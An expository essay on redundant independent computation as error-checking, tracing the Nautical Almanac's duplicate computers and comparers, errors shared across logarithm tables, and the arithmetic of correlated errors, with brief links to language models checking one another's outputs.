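# Redundant independent computation as a way to verify AI outputs, from mathematical tables to language models

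## Why tables were computed twice, and what agreement proves

Redundant computation means having two or more parties work out the same result separately, then comparing their answers. Makers of mathematical tables relied on it from the eighteenth century to the twentieth, employing people who worked with pens and, later, desk machines. Software engineers adopted it for programs whose faults could be dangerous, and developers now use it on language models. A language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write code or grade another model's work. Models from rival companies share much of their training data because developers gather much of it from the same websites, books and code collections, and sometimes train one model on another's output.

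A second computation is useful as a check only to the extent that its errors differ from those in the first. Table makers encountered the problem of shared errors long ago, and their records show in some detail which mistakes a second computation caught and which it missed.

### What the tables were for

Before electronic calculators, people who needed the sine of an angle or the product of two long numbers looked it up in a printed table or pieced it together from several. They did much of this work with tables of logarithms. The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. For example, a surveyor could multiply 2 by 3 by adding 0.30103 and 0.47712 to get 0.77815, which is the table's entry for 6. Thomas Colby, who ran the Ordnance Survey of Ireland in the 1820s, wanted about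 250 sets of seven-figure tables for fieldwork, according to *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1987).

Navigation needed far more. To find longitude, a sailor could measure the angle between the moon and a star, look up the Greenwich time at which that angle would occur, and compare it with the time on board. A table wrong by one minute of time put the ship fifteen nautical miles out at the equator. Dionysius Lardner, in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), reckoned that predicting the place of a single fixed star took at least ten tables, and that Jupiter and Saturn took 116 each. (Lardner was a popular lecturer on science. Some editions of the article carry the name of Charles Babbage, the mathematician whose calculating machine it promotes.)

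The people who did this work were called computers, a word that mostly meant a person until the middle of the twentieth century (Daston, 2017, *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*). Some knew little beyond basic arithmetic. *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* (Grier, 2001) describes others as near equals of the scientists they served, who might have become scientists themselves but for their class, schooling, sex or ethnicity. Edwin Dunkin started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, and worked from eight in the morning until eight at night, filling in printed forms to calculate the position of Mercury. He took the figures for the forms from an earlier astronomer's tables. Because computers used existing tables to make new ones, old errors could be carried into new work.

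### Where errors got in

Lardner picked forty volumes of tables at random and counted more than 3,700 errors listed in their own errata. But Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, argues that Lardner played up the errors to please lecture audiences and ignored how decades of use had reduced the errors in the better tables. The individual cases are more useful than the total because they show at what stage a figure went wrong.

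Some errors in tables came from poor source data rather than arithmetic. The *Nautical Almanac*, the British yearbook of predicted astronomical positions, used one set of lunar tables for ten years before better observations led to its replacement, and a celebrated set of 1806 lasted only six. A wrong formula or starting value also causes errors in many entries. In the *Opus Palatinum*, a trigonometric work of 1596, the first cotangent was wrong in its last nine figures, and the method of computation carried the error, slowly shrinking, through 86 pages.

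A comparison of Michael Taylor's 1792 logarithms with an independently computed French manuscript revealed nineteen errors in Taylor. Lardner found that eighteen were mistakes in carrying, with eleven carries missing and seven too many. The nineteenth was a 9 turned upside down in the type.

That last error belongs to the stages after the arithmetic: copying out the results for the printer, setting them in type and printing them. Even correctly set type could acquire errors on the press. In one case the sticky inking balls pulled out a loose 4 and a loose 8, and the pressmen swapped them when putting them back. According to Campbell-Kelly, Babbage was convinced that typesetting and printing produced far more errors than computation did. Corrections had errors too. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 listed the nineteen corrections to Taylor. The volume for 1833 corrected a mistake in that list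 but got the correction wrong, and Lardner expected that the volume for 1836 would have to print an erratum of the erratum of the errata.

### Building a table by addition

Working out every entry from its formula was slow and took skill. The method of differences turns most of the job into addition. Babbage, in *Difference Engine No. I*, a chapter of memoirs, recommends the square numbers as an exercise:

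| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | |
| 6 | 36 | | |

Each first difference is the gap between a square and the next one, and each second difference is the gap between neighbouring first differences. The second differences are always 2, so anyone who has the top row (1, 3, 2) can continue the table using only addition. 1 + 3 gives the next square, 4, and 3 + 2 gives the next first difference, 5. Then 4 + 5 gives 9, and 5 + 2 gives 7. Fourth powers work the same way, except that the differences only become constant at the fourth level, where they are always 24.

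Over a short stretch of a logarithm table, some column of differences is constant to a fixed number of decimals, though no column is constant throughout. A skilled calculator therefore computes pivot values and their differences directly from the formula at intervals, and less skilled people fill in the values between pivots by adding.

The French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised a workforce around this in the 1790s to produce logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the revolutionary government. *Babbage's Letter to Sir Humphry Davy* (1822) describes three tiers. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight calculators used these to compute starting numbers, which were two hundred entries apart for the logarithms. Sixty to eighty others did the additions and subtractions. Grier adds that most of them were former servants of the aristocracy.

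The method has a drawback, which Babbage explains in the memoirs. When each entry comes straight from the formula, a slip spoils that entry and no other. When entries come from addition, a slip spoils everything below it. If a computer adds 9 and 7 and writes 17, the next two squares come out as 26 and 37. In return there is a cheap test, which is to compute the last entry directly and see whether it matches. Six times six is 36, so the run that ended in 37 contains a mistake. Babbage thought that a match at the end made one "quite certain" of every term in between. This goes slightly too far, since two slips in opposite directions can cancel before the end, but a single slip in the adding has no way to hide. (Subtracting neighbouring entries in a finished table also exposes an isolated error, as a jump in an otherwise smooth column.)

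### Disagreement and agreement

In duplicate computation, two or more parties work out the same values without seeing each other's work. Someone else, the comparer, then compares the results and resolves the differences. Prony's labourers, by Daston's account, did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day in duplicate, and the calculators in the middle tier compared the two sets. In 1821, Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing the work of two human computers when Babbage, dismayed at the discrepancies, wished that "these calculations had been executed by steam".

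If two computers return different values for the same entry, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement proves much less, because both values could be wrong in the same way. It does make an error less likely, but how much less depends on how often the two computers go wrong on the same entry.

Let p₁ be the chance that the first computer gets an entry wrong and p₂ the chance that the second does. Then

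P(both wrong) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when one computer's being wrong on an entry makes the other's being wrong no more likely, and with equal error rates it is 1 when they always go wrong on the same entries. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula for pairs of language models that judge the same false claims, but the algebra holds for any two parties. Score each entry 1 if a computer gets it wrong and 0 if not. The covariance of the two scores is, by definition, P(both wrong) minus p₁·p₂. It also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 score is √(p(1−p)). Setting the two expressions equal gives the formula.

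Suppose each computer is wrong on 1% of entries. With independent errors, both are wrong on 0.01% of them. With ρ = 0.1 the figure is 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.99%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times as much. In a table of 10,000 entries one would expect roughly this:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both computers wrong | 1 | 11 | 100 |
| Only one wrong, so the results differ | 198 | 178 | 0 |

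In this example, even a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that the second computer has made a mistake on an entry the first got wrong from 1% to about 11%. (Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of around 0.25 between language models' answers.) Correlated errors also produce fewer discrepancies, as the bottom row shows, so a manager who judged the pairs by discrepancies alone would think the worse pair was more careful.

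The problem also grows as the computers improve. A correlation of 0.1 between their errors nearly doubles the rate of joint error if each is wrong 10% of the time, but multiplies it by about a hundred if each is wrong 0.1% of the time. When two good computers are both wrong on an entry, the cause is nearly always something they have in common.

### Fourteen digits against yes or no

An error gets past the comparer only if both computers are wrong and their wrong answers match. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always match, and all eleven joint errors in the example would pass.

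Prony's logarithms ran to fourteen decimals. If a slip changes one of those digits at random, it can produce 14 × 9 = 126 different wrong numbers, so two unrelated slips on the same entry match, and escape the comparer, about once in 126 times. Real slips were less random. If nearly all of them are carrying mistakes, as in Taylor's tables, each leaves some digit one too high or one too low, and there are fewer than thirty likely wrong values. Even so, a match on fourteen digits is much stronger evidence than a match on a verdict.

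A report of a fourteen-digit number can be credible even though any particular number of that length was very improbable beforehand. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, makes a similar point about witnesses. A person who reports the winning number in a fair lottery is reporting something very unlikely, but only because it is so specific, and that does not make the person less credible. When a report does reduce a witness's credibility, agreement with an independent witness can restore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a related idea, that agreeing testimonies in court can support a verdict when no single one would be enough. Agreement does not help if the witnesses all got the number from the same source.

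### Four ways of failing together

Duplicates can fail together through a common source, a common method, common habits or difficulty, and contact between the parties.

Agreement between independent computers doesn't rule out errors from a source they share. Babbage told Davy of a friend who had corrected more than five hundred errors in a French set of solar and lunar tables, and called such errors especially dangerous because "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors". Cross-verification, which compares a table with one that other people made elsewhere, has the same weakness. Campbell-Kelly writes that for almost three hundred years, every published table of logarithms descended from two works of the 1620s, by Henry Briggs and Adriaan Vlacq. Babbage's own table of 1827 went through nine readings against tables by six earlier authors. These readings were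 good at catching printers' mistakes, and found 32 errors in the sheets read just before the printing plates were made and another eight in the plates. But they would have missed any error that all six authors had inherited. Language models with overlapping training data can also agree on the same errors.

People who use the same method can get the same wrong result, even if their data is sound and they work carefully. Two of Prony's labourers who received the same faulty starting difference would have added correctly and still reached the same wrong totals. Lardner called separate human computers the "most certain and effectual check" on errors of computation, and thought the check even more decisive if they used different methods.

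Shared habits are harder to design out. People who learned arithmetic the same way may well drop a carry in the same place. Errors can also coincide without a shared habit, because some entries are harder than others. Suppose nine entries in ten are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and the two computers each get 10% of the rest wrong, independently. Each is then wrong on 1% of the whole table, as before, but both are wrong on 0.1% of it, ten times what independence over the whole table would predict. The difference in difficulty alone gives their errors a correlation of about 0.09.

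If one computer copies the other's sheet, ρ goes to 1 and the second computation verifies nothing. The computers of the early *Nautical Almanac* worked at home and were paid by the piece, so anyone who could get a colleague's finished calculations for a month had a reason to copy them.

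## Two computers and a comparer at the Nautical Almanac

The *Nautical Almanac* routinely used duplicate computation for about forty years. Nevil Maskelyne set up the system in 1765, soon after becoming Astronomer Royal, the head of the observatory at Greenwich. He had found longitude from the moon on voyages to St Helena and Barbados, and he knew the method worked but could take a sailor four hours of arithmetic. Tables worked out in advance on land cut this to about thirty minutes, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*. The Board of Longitude, a public body that judged proposals for finding longitude and awarded prizes, paid for the work.

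### One month of the Almanac

A month's tables filled twelve pages, according to Romero, a historical interpreter at Colonial Williamsburg. They covered the sun, the moon, the most prominent stars, eclipses and the moons of Jupiter. To find their longitude, sailors needed the table of lunar distances, which gave the angle between the moon and various stars at three-hour intervals of Greenwich time. If a sailor's measured angle fell between two entries, he estimated the Greenwich time by proportion.

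Work on the first volume, for 1767, started slowly. *A (not so) brief history of lunar distances* (de Grijs, 2020) quotes the Board's minutes. In June 1765 the Board engaged Israel Lyons, a mathematician and botanist, and George Witchell, a watchmaker, to calculate the whole year. By October both were behind, and the Board paid John Mapson and William Wales, two computers it had already engaged for the 1768 volume, to help. The figures for 1767 were ready for the printer by the end of 1766, according to Royal Museums Greenwich.

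In the regular arrangement, two computers each calculated January to June, two others each calculated July to December, and a comparer checked the work of all four. The computers followed written instructions from Maskelyne, with blanks for the answers. Times Higher Education's *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?* likens these instructions to computer programs. A mistake in them could have misled both computers in a pair.

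The two computers worked far apart. History of Information's *Computing the "Nautical Almanac", Called the "Seaman's Bible"* describes the arrangement as an early case of organised collaboration between people in different places. John Edwards, a clergyman, worked in Ludlow, near the Welsh border. Henry Andrews, who stayed in the job for four decades, was writing to the Board from Royston in Hertfordshire in 1815. Computers at such a distance could still exchange results by letter, but they were unlikely to see each other's sheets by accident.

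Both sets of results went to the comparer. The first comparer was Richard Dunthorne, a Cambridge professor's butler who had published tables of the moon's motion in 1739. His full title was "Comparer of the Ephemerides and Corrector of the Proofs" (an ephemeris is a table of predicted positions in the sky). He therefore settled disagreements between the computers and then looked for the printer's mistakes.

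Malachy Hitchins, who had worked as a miner when young, became a computer at Greenwich in 1767 and a comparer in 1768. He kept the post until he died in 1809, and for most of that time he was also vicar of St Hilary, in the far west of Cornwall. His long tenure gave the Almanac a very experienced checker, but it also meant that for decades one man decided which of two conflicting figures went into print. Duplicate computation gave no protection if he chose the wrong figure or "corrected" a right one.

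*Mathematics at the Meridian*, a history of mathematics at Greenwich, presents Maskelyne's organisation as a forerunner of methods used in safety-critical computing. The methods are similar, even in using separate workers who follow the same written specification.

### What the checking cost and what it was up against

Computers earned £70 for a full year of tables in the first volume and £75 in the second. Edwards received £6 5s a month from 1773, which also comes to £75 a year. Because every month needed two computers, a year's calculations cost £150 before the comparer's fee. Wartime inflation later pushed the rates up to £225 for a computer and £250 for a comparer. At those rates the Board spent £700 on a year of tables, about two-thirds of it (£475) on checking, which meant the second computation and the comparison.

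Few people did this work at any one time. Croarken (2003), in *Tabulating the heavens*, calls them a small network, and Colonial Williamsburg counts some 35 computers between 1765 and 1811. The catalogue entry for Maskelyne's surviving accounts, Cambridge University Library's *Account book for computers and comparers* (2005), lists 32 people. Some appear for only a year or two, but Andrews appears from 1769 to 1810 and Hitchins from 1768 to 1808.

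Other tables by the same people give some idea of how often they made mistakes. Lyons led the compilation of a volume known as the Cambridge Tables (1772), which helped sailors correct a measured lunar distance for the bending of light by the air and for the shift in the moon's apparent place that comes from viewing it from the earth's surface instead of its centre. According to De Grijs, it contained about 300,000 corrections on 1,104 pages. This seems to be the work that Lardner describes as ending with seven pages of errata, which listed more than 1,100 errors and contained mistakes of their own. If so, at least one entry in about 270 was wrong, counting both the printer's mistakes and the computers'.

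Charles Hutton, who appears in Maskelyne's accounts for 1777 to 1779, also made a multiplication table for the Board. Somebody later recomputed one page of it and found about forty errors. That figure may overstate the usual error rate, because Lardner was keen to make hand computation look bad and the page chosen for recomputing may have been unusually poor. But error rates like this explain why the Board was willing to pay for every calculation to be done twice.

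If two computers each got one entry in 270 wrong, both would be wrong on about one entry in 73,000 if their errors were independent, but on about one in 2,600 if their errors had a correlation of 0.1.

### Mary Edwards

In 1784 John Edwards died after breathing arsenic fumes while working on a telescope mirror. His widow, Mary, asked Maskelyne whether she could continue the computing in her own name. It emerged that she had been doing nearly all of it since he was first hired, eleven years earlier. Maskelyne and the Board agreed, and her income continued without an apparent break.

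Even then the records stayed out of date for years. Cambridge University Library lists an account for John Edwards that runs to 1790, six years after his death, and one for Mary that starts only in 1795. Perhaps a clerk left the old heading in place. Maskelyne may also have known more than the accounts show, since he had visited the family several times. But nobody could have learned from the accounts who was doing the calculations.

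This matters for duplicate computation because a comparer can't tell from the figures who produced them. The hidden substitute here was better than most of the officially employed computers. Romero writes that others took several months to compute eight weeks' worth of tables, and that she usually needed less than half as long. But if both computers assigned a month had quietly passed their work to the same relative or neighbour, Hitchins would have received two matching sheets made by one person, and the accounts would still have shown two names.

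The work also became concentrated among fewer people. Edwards was soon computing all twelve months, which was half of the Almanac's computing load. Her daughters helped, and according to Royal Museums Greenwich she assisted in teaching new computers. If one of her pupils ever computed the other copy of a month she was working on, the two would have shared more habits than strangers would.

By 1793 the computers had worked so far ahead that the Almanac was in print for the next ten years, and the Board suspended computing for more than four years. Edwards received £34 for loss of time. Printing so far ahead helped sailors on long voyages, but it also meant that they might rely on predictions based on ten-year-old knowledge of the moon's motion.

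When Hitchins died in 1809, Edwards took over the comparing for six months of each almanac while still computing another six, until a permanent replacement arrived later that year. Presumably she did not compare the months she had computed, since she would have been checking her own work. But with so few qualified people, the roles of computer and comparer were hard to separate.

### The same books of tables

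In July 1765 the Board asked Maskelyne to supply the computers with "the proper Books of Tables". To predict where the moon would be, a computer looked up its average position for the date and then added or subtracted a series of corrections, each from its own table. A wrong entry in one of those tables would have caused the same error in both computers' work, so Hitchins could not have caught it by comparing their results.

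The early volumes relied on the tables of Tobias Mayer, a German astronomer. The Almanac used his lunar tables until 1776 and his solar tables until the volume for 1804. Francis Baily, an astronomer who later campaigned to reform the Almanac, found more than 500 errors in solar and lunar tables that, according to Lardner, the Almanac's computers had long used. These may well be the French tables that Babbage had in mind when he warned Davy about shared sources, because the subject and the number of errors match. If so, the computers would have used them after Mayer's, in the early nineteenth century.

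The count of 500 shows that both computers relied on books with many errors, but it doesn't measure how much harm those errors did. Some may have been in the last digit, where they would hardly have changed a ship's calculated position.

The comparer could catch some of these errors by checking the differences between predictions. Because the moon moves smoothly, a single wrong entry in a source table would usually cause a jump in those differences. The Almanac Office relied on this check in the 1920s and 1930s. The check did not catch slight errors in the underlying theory or the starting position, because they shifted every prediction a little and left the column smooth.

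Errors of that sort could be large. De Grijs reports that the lunar tables of the 1760s were uncertain by about an arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. The moon takes nearly two minutes to move that far against the stars, so an error that size in its predicted place would shift a ship's calculated position at the equator by about 27 nautical miles.

James Cook and his astronomer, Charles Green, had the same problem when they used the Almanac at sea. On the *Endeavour* voyage of 1768 to 1771, they often measured the same lunar distance separately, and their readings often differed by an arcminute or more. Comparing the readings could reveal errors from their sextants or eyesight, but not errors in the Almanac, because they both used it.

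The positions of the stars were another shared input. In 1803 the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande complained in a letter about Maskelyne's list of 34 reference stars, which Lalande's colleagues had "used with complete confidence". When they recalculated the list from observations, they found that its right ascensions (the stars' east–west positions in the sky) were five or six seconds too small, and that they would have to correct all their catalogues, tables and planetary positions. Lalande thought Maskelyne should have hired a computer and checked the result more than once. A second computation would have helped if the error was in Maskelyne's arithmetic, but a computer working from the same faulty observations would have found the same wrong positions.

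Before 1790, checking the British lunar distances against those in the French almanac, the *Connaissance des Temps*, mostly tested how well the French had copied. The French distances started out as a translation of Maskelyne's, and the French did not publish tables for the Paris meridian, with a full-time computer of their own, until 1790. In 1774 a critic who signed as "A Sea Officer" noticed that parts of the British and French tables matched and concluded that the British had copied. The match was a good reason for suspicion, but according to a 2012 blog post for Royal Museums Greenwich, the copying went the other way.

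### Decline and reform

The system lost its comparer in 1809, and Maskelyne, who organised it, died in 1811. The next Astronomer Royal, John Pond, improved the observatory's instruments but paid less attention to the Almanac, and errors began to appear in it. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the work suffered after Maskelyne's death.

Mary Edwards, by then one of the most experienced computers, had her share cut to eight months of each volume. She petitioned the Board and the House of Commons and won twelve months' wages for those eight months of work, but she never returned to comparing. Computers still did the calculations under Pond, so the trouble probably had more to do with supervision than with computing things twice. Someone had to choose the source tables, keep the instructions up to date and notice when a computer's work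 was getting worse, and Maskelyne had done much of this himself.

The Longitude Act of 1818 put the Almanac under Thomas Young, a physician and physicist who also became the Board's secretary. The Almanac now had a superintendent of its own, but the complaints continued. The *History of the Royal Astronomical Society* credits Baily with the first call for reform, in 1819. Baily pointed out that the Board now had £4,000 a year and could afford to enlarge the Almanac. He then published daily positions of the pole star for 1820 to 1822 himself.

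The dispute was partly about what the Almanac was for. A committee of the Astronomical Society later argued that the Almanac's tables should help people map coasts and harbours as well as fix a ship's position. More tables meant more computing and more for a comparer to check.

The controversy lasted through the 1820s, and the Board was abolished in 1828. William Stratford, an astronomer, became superintendent of the Almanac in 1831, and the computing moved to a civil service office in London the following year. Civil service rules excluded almost all women, and Eliza Edwards, who had continued computing after her mother's death in 1815, lost the work. Stratford could tell more easily than Maskelyne who had done each calculation, but his computers now worked in the same office, so he could no longer rely on distance to keep them from comparing results.

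## The errors that separate tables and separate computers shared

In the 1820s and 1830s, Babbage and Lardner gathered cases in which separate tables, or separate people, had produced the same wrong number. In the earliest, which Babbage described to Davy in 1822, human computers all relied on the same faulty French solar and lunar tables. Most of the errors in those tables looked like printers' mistakes. When Babbage and a friend looked through the friend's corrected copy, they noticed another error on the fourth page they opened.

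Both writers had something to gain from such stories, because Babbage wanted the government to pay for a calculating machine. Swade notes that four of the five papers Babbage wrote about it in the second half of 1822 dealt with its mathematical uses, and that he stressed errors most in the letter to Davy, which he meant for a wider public. Experts in England, Sweden and France later rejected the claim that table makers needed the machine. The anecdotes therefore deserve less weight than the cases that others can check, and anyone can check the best of those cases digit by digit.

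### Six wrong logarithms

While preparing his own table of logarithms for the Ordnance Survey of Ireland, Babbage had readers compare the proofs with older tables. Several of the older tables shared errors, so he looked up the same numbers in others and found six wrong logarithms in nearly all of them. He traced the six to the ten-figure tables that Vlacq published at Gouda in 1628, and blamed "the universal system of copying which prevails in such works". *A reconstruction of Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)* (Roegel, 2012) reprints Babbage's notice about the errors, with a list of what each table gave.

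Lardner reported that all six errors appeared in thirteen tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, and in six other tables from Paris, Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. He simplified slightly, since Babbage's list shows that Taylor's tables and three editions of Charles Hutton's did not have the first two errors. Only Georg Vega's tables, the later printings of Jean-François Callet's and Babbage's own were believed to be free of all six.

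| Number | Last five of ten decimals, correct | The same in Vlacq | Last two of seven decimals, correct | As usually copied | Seven-figure tables wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,626 | 38751 | 39751 | 39 | 40 | 11 / 7 |
| 38,962 | 12420 | 13420 | 12 | 13 | 12 / 6 |
| 57,628 | 35475 | 35875 | 35 | 36 | 15 / 3 |
| 57,629 | 10836 | 10436 | 11 | 10 | 16 / 2 |
| 63,747 | 97512 | 97412 | 98 | 97 | 16 / 2 |
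| 67,951 | 58524 | 58424 | 59 | 58 | 16 / 2 |

The last column counts the eighteen seven-figure tables on Babbage's list. A majority vote of those tables would have chosen the wrong figure in all six cases. Some of the eighteen are editions of the same work, but if each author gets a single vote, the wrong figure still wins five times and ties once.

The errors at 57,628 and 57,629 came from the loose 4 and 8 that the pressmen swapped. Both pieces of type belonged in the eighth decimal place. Later compilers who wanted only seven decimals dropped the eighth, but they looked at it first to decide whether to round up. The logarithm of 57,628 ends in 35475, which should shorten to 35. With an 8 in place of the 4 it ended in 35875, so they rounded it to 36. On the next line the 4 had the opposite effect, and what should have been 11 became 10. Lardner counted sixteen tables that this accident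 had spoiled, although none of them contained the misplaced digits. (A table of 1633 by E. Wingate seems to have cut off the extra digits without rounding, which happened to give the right figure for 57,628.)

Babbage thought it remarkable that all four of the eighth-place errors changed the seventh figure. This is less surprising given that he was checking a seven-figure table and would not have noticed any of Vlacq's mistakes that disappeared in the rounding.

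Shortening the tables also hid some errors from a difference check. In a correct ten-figure table, the logarithm of 63,747 differs from its two neighbours by 68,128 and 68,127 units of the last place. Vlacq's error changes these differences to 68,028 and 68,227, a jump that anyone who subtracted neighbouring entries would see. At seven figures, the correct differences are 69 and 68, and the wrong ones are 68 and 69. Both pairs look normal.

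Shared errors are good evidence of copying. The Royal Society owned a table of logarithms in Chinese characters, which a Père Gaubil had presented in 1750. It had no title page or preface and named no source. Babbage looked up the six numbers, found all six errors, and concluded that its makers had copied Vlacq. Two tables of 100,000 logarithms are very unlikely to share these six mistakes unless one derives from the other. The correct entries could not have shown this, since they would be the same in any correct table.

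Corrections did not spread as reliably as errors. The mathematician Pitiscus recomputed the 86 pages of the *Opus Palatinum* that had faulty cotangents, and the corrected pages went into the copies still in stock. Schulze, a compiler in Berlin whose tables also contained Vlacq's six errors, later reprinted the whole faulty section because he had worked from a library copy that still had the old pages.

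### Babbage's nine readings

The cross-checking of Babbage's 1827 table of logarithms was about as thorough as anyone had attempted. Campbell-Kelly explains that Babbage had a printer set the logarithms from Callet's 1795 table, without recomputing them, and then had readers repeatedly compare the proofs with other tables.

They found few errors for a table of 98,000 logarithms, and most were the printer's. Of the 32 errors caught before the plates were made, ten were wrong figures in the logarithms, four were in the columns of differences, and eighteen were in the dots that Babbage placed under last figures that had been rounded up. Eight of the ten wrong figures were on the first sheet, before the printing house had settled into its routine. Of the eight errors found in the plates, seven were in the logarithms and one was in the differences.

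The readings also introduced an error. According to a note in the *Philosophical Magazine* for June 1827, which Roegel reprints, the early proofs gave the correct ending for the logarithm of 24,626, which is 3939. The first readers had used older tables that already contained the correction from Vega. Different readers did the next three readings and accidentally used uncorrected copies, so they changed the ending to 3940. Later readers caught this, but only after the plates had been made, so the first edition had one of Vlacq's errors in the table and the correction in a list at the front.

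Two months after dating the preface, Babbage read a notice to the Astronomical Society that still listed his table as free of all six errors. In Roegel's reprint, the Society's published summary of the notice has 3940 again, this time in a column of correct values.

The last 8,000 entries were less accurate. The readers checked the proofs against Vega's table only up to 100,000. Beyond that they used Callet's table, from which the printer had taken the figures, so they could catch typesetting mistakes but not Callet's own. In 1962 the compilers of an index of mathematical tables had these entries checked against a 1910 table and found two serious errors and 450 errors of one unit in the last digit, or about one in every eighteen entries.

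Campbell-Kelly connects these errors with hurried proof-reading. Colby had to finish supervising the proof-reading from a tent on top of an Irish mountain, in wind and rain, and admitted that he had skimped on the later part. But Roegel points out that Babbage copied this part of the table from Callet, who never took much care with the last digits. If the errors came from Callet, checking the proofs more carefully against his table would not have revealed them.

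Nor was a second author much help. In 1845 William Galbraith listed two wrong logarithms above 100,000 that appeared in Callet, Babbage, Hutton and an edition of Vega, and thought that the other three had copied them from Callet. He remarked that "great pretensions are made by all to extreme care". (His own correction of the second one, at least as reprinted, has a wrong digit in it.)

### The same slip from separate people

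People computing separately can make the same error without copying, as happened with the star χ Cephei. The Astronomical Society had published a catalogue of 2,881 stars, and two people had separately computed the position of each. For χ Cephei they got the same incorrect right ascension, identical in every figure. Stratford, the future superintendent of the *Nautical Almanac*, compared and examined the results without noticing the error. Baily then noticed a discrepancy, recomputed the star's position, and got the same wrong answer. Lardner, who cites the Society's *Memoirs* for the story, adds that Baily discovered his mistake only by accident, when he went over the calculation a second time.

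Baily presumably used the same formula and starting data in his second attempt as in his first. If he did, the error was in the working and not in a source that everyone shared.

This case is slightly weaker evidence than the number of people involved suggests. Baily probably knew the published figure before he started, and getting the same number may have made him less inclined to look for a mistake. Stratford had done much of the catalogue's computing himself until ill health stopped him, so he may have been one of the two computers whose results he compared. Perhaps only two of the failures were fully independent, although it is still remarkable that two would match in every figure.

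Lardner's other example is more striking but rests on hearsay. He had "reason to know" that on many occasions three or more of Prony's computers, working separately, got the same wrong number. He does not name his informant. It may have been Babbage, who had consulted Prony's manuscripts in Paris and knew several of the people responsible for them. Lardner adds that Stratford had seen something similar more than once.

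If the reports are even roughly true, the errors were not independent. Suppose that each computer got one entry in a hundred wrong, and that only ten wrong answers to any entry were at all likely, each as likely as the others. The chance that three independent computers would all return the same wrong answer is then

10 × (0.01 ÷ 10)³ = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. Prony's tables had about 420,000 entries. Even if three people had computed every one of them, this should have happened about once in 240 projects of that size, and Lardner says that it happened many times in one.

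Some of Prony's cases may have come from a faulty starting number rather than mistakes in addition. Lardner counts them all as errors of computation but gives no details that would distinguish the two causes.

Separate people sometimes make the same error because of the number they are working on. The decimal part of the logarithm of 22,397 begins .35018984999933, which rounds to .3501898 at seven decimals. But a computer who first works to ten decimals gets .3501898500, and by the usual rule rounds this up to .3501899. Two or three careful people working separately in this way would all get the same wrong figure.

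Babbage's readers found 93 logarithms for which Vega's ten figures left this doubt. Babbage had many of them calculated to fifteen figures and looked up others in Prony's manuscripts. By his count, two were so close to halfway that even at twelve figures they ended in 49999 or 50000. Roegel recomputed the whole table in 2012 and also found two, the logarithms of 22,397 and 61,663.

Most traps are less clear-cut than this one. People can easily forget a carry when a number contains a long run of nines, or add a quantity that is usually added but occasionally has to be subtracted. Mathematical knowledge does not seem to have protected against such errors. Lardner mentions in a footnote that the computers who made the fewest errors were those who understood nothing beyond addition. Perhaps they followed the form exactly, whereas people who understood the calculation sometimes wrote down what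 they expected to see.

### Different methods as a remedy

Lardner concluded that agreement between tables was "not a decisive test of their correctness", even if their makers had certainly not copied one another. He advised that separate computers use different methods. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, computer scientists in Toulouse, trace the idea of using dissimilar computations to detect errors back to his article.

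Lardner's preferred solution was Babbage's machine. A machine would not miss a carry, but it would still produce a wrong answer if given the wrong formula or the wrong starting numbers. Babbage addressed this problem when he designed the Analytical Engine, a later and more general machine that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. *On the mathematical powers of the calculating engine*, his manuscript of December 1837, sets out separate checks for the numbers and for the formula.

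To check the numbers, the engine would print each constant as it entered, so that the people who had ordered the calculation could compare it with the one they had supplied. To check the formula, Babbage suggested giving the cards a different colour for each arithmetic operation and counting them, and working three or four easy cases with a pen. A very complicated formula could also be arranged algebraically in "two or more totally distinct ways", with a set of cards for each, and all the sets run on the same constants. If the results agreed, he thought, one could be "quite secure" of their accuracy.

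Elsewhere in the manuscript he rearranges a formula to save time, and the two versions show how such a check would work:

(a²c + b²a + c²b) ÷ abc = a/b + b/c + c/a

The left side takes eight multiplications, two additions and a division. The right side takes three divisions and two additions. With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, both come to 3.4167. A card out of place on one side would almost certainly make the results differ. But if an attendant enters c as 5, both sides come to 3.7667. Running the formula in two ways is therefore a good test of the cards but not of the constants, which need the separate check that Babbage gave them.

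χ Cephei is the case that Lardner's remedy suits best. If the slip came from some awkward step in the usual formula, a second computer with a different formula would have had no occasion to make it. If it came from a step that every method needs, such as copying down the star's old position, changing the formula would have made less difference.

With Prony's computers, whether a second method would have caught an error depends on where it diverged from the first. Two groups that started from the same wrong number would have agreed even if they added in different ways. A calculator who worked out the last entry of the run directly from the formula would have exposed the mistake.

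Recomputing by either the same method or a different one would have caught Vlacq's six errors. The compilers who repeated them had compared and edited without recomputing. Recomputing would also have caught most of Callet's careless last figures, provided it was carried to enough decimals. A different formula does not help with the logarithm of 22,397 if both computers stop at ten decimals, because they will then round the same misleading digits.

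Roegel's recomputation applied the remedy to all 108,000 logarithms. He calculated them with two different pieces of software and got identical results, which he regards as certifying the new table. The agreement is strong evidence that the logarithms are correct, but weaker evidence that the rounding is, because he used the same rounding rule both times. He did also check that no logarithm in the range was close enough to the point between rounding up and rounding down to be rounded the wrong way.

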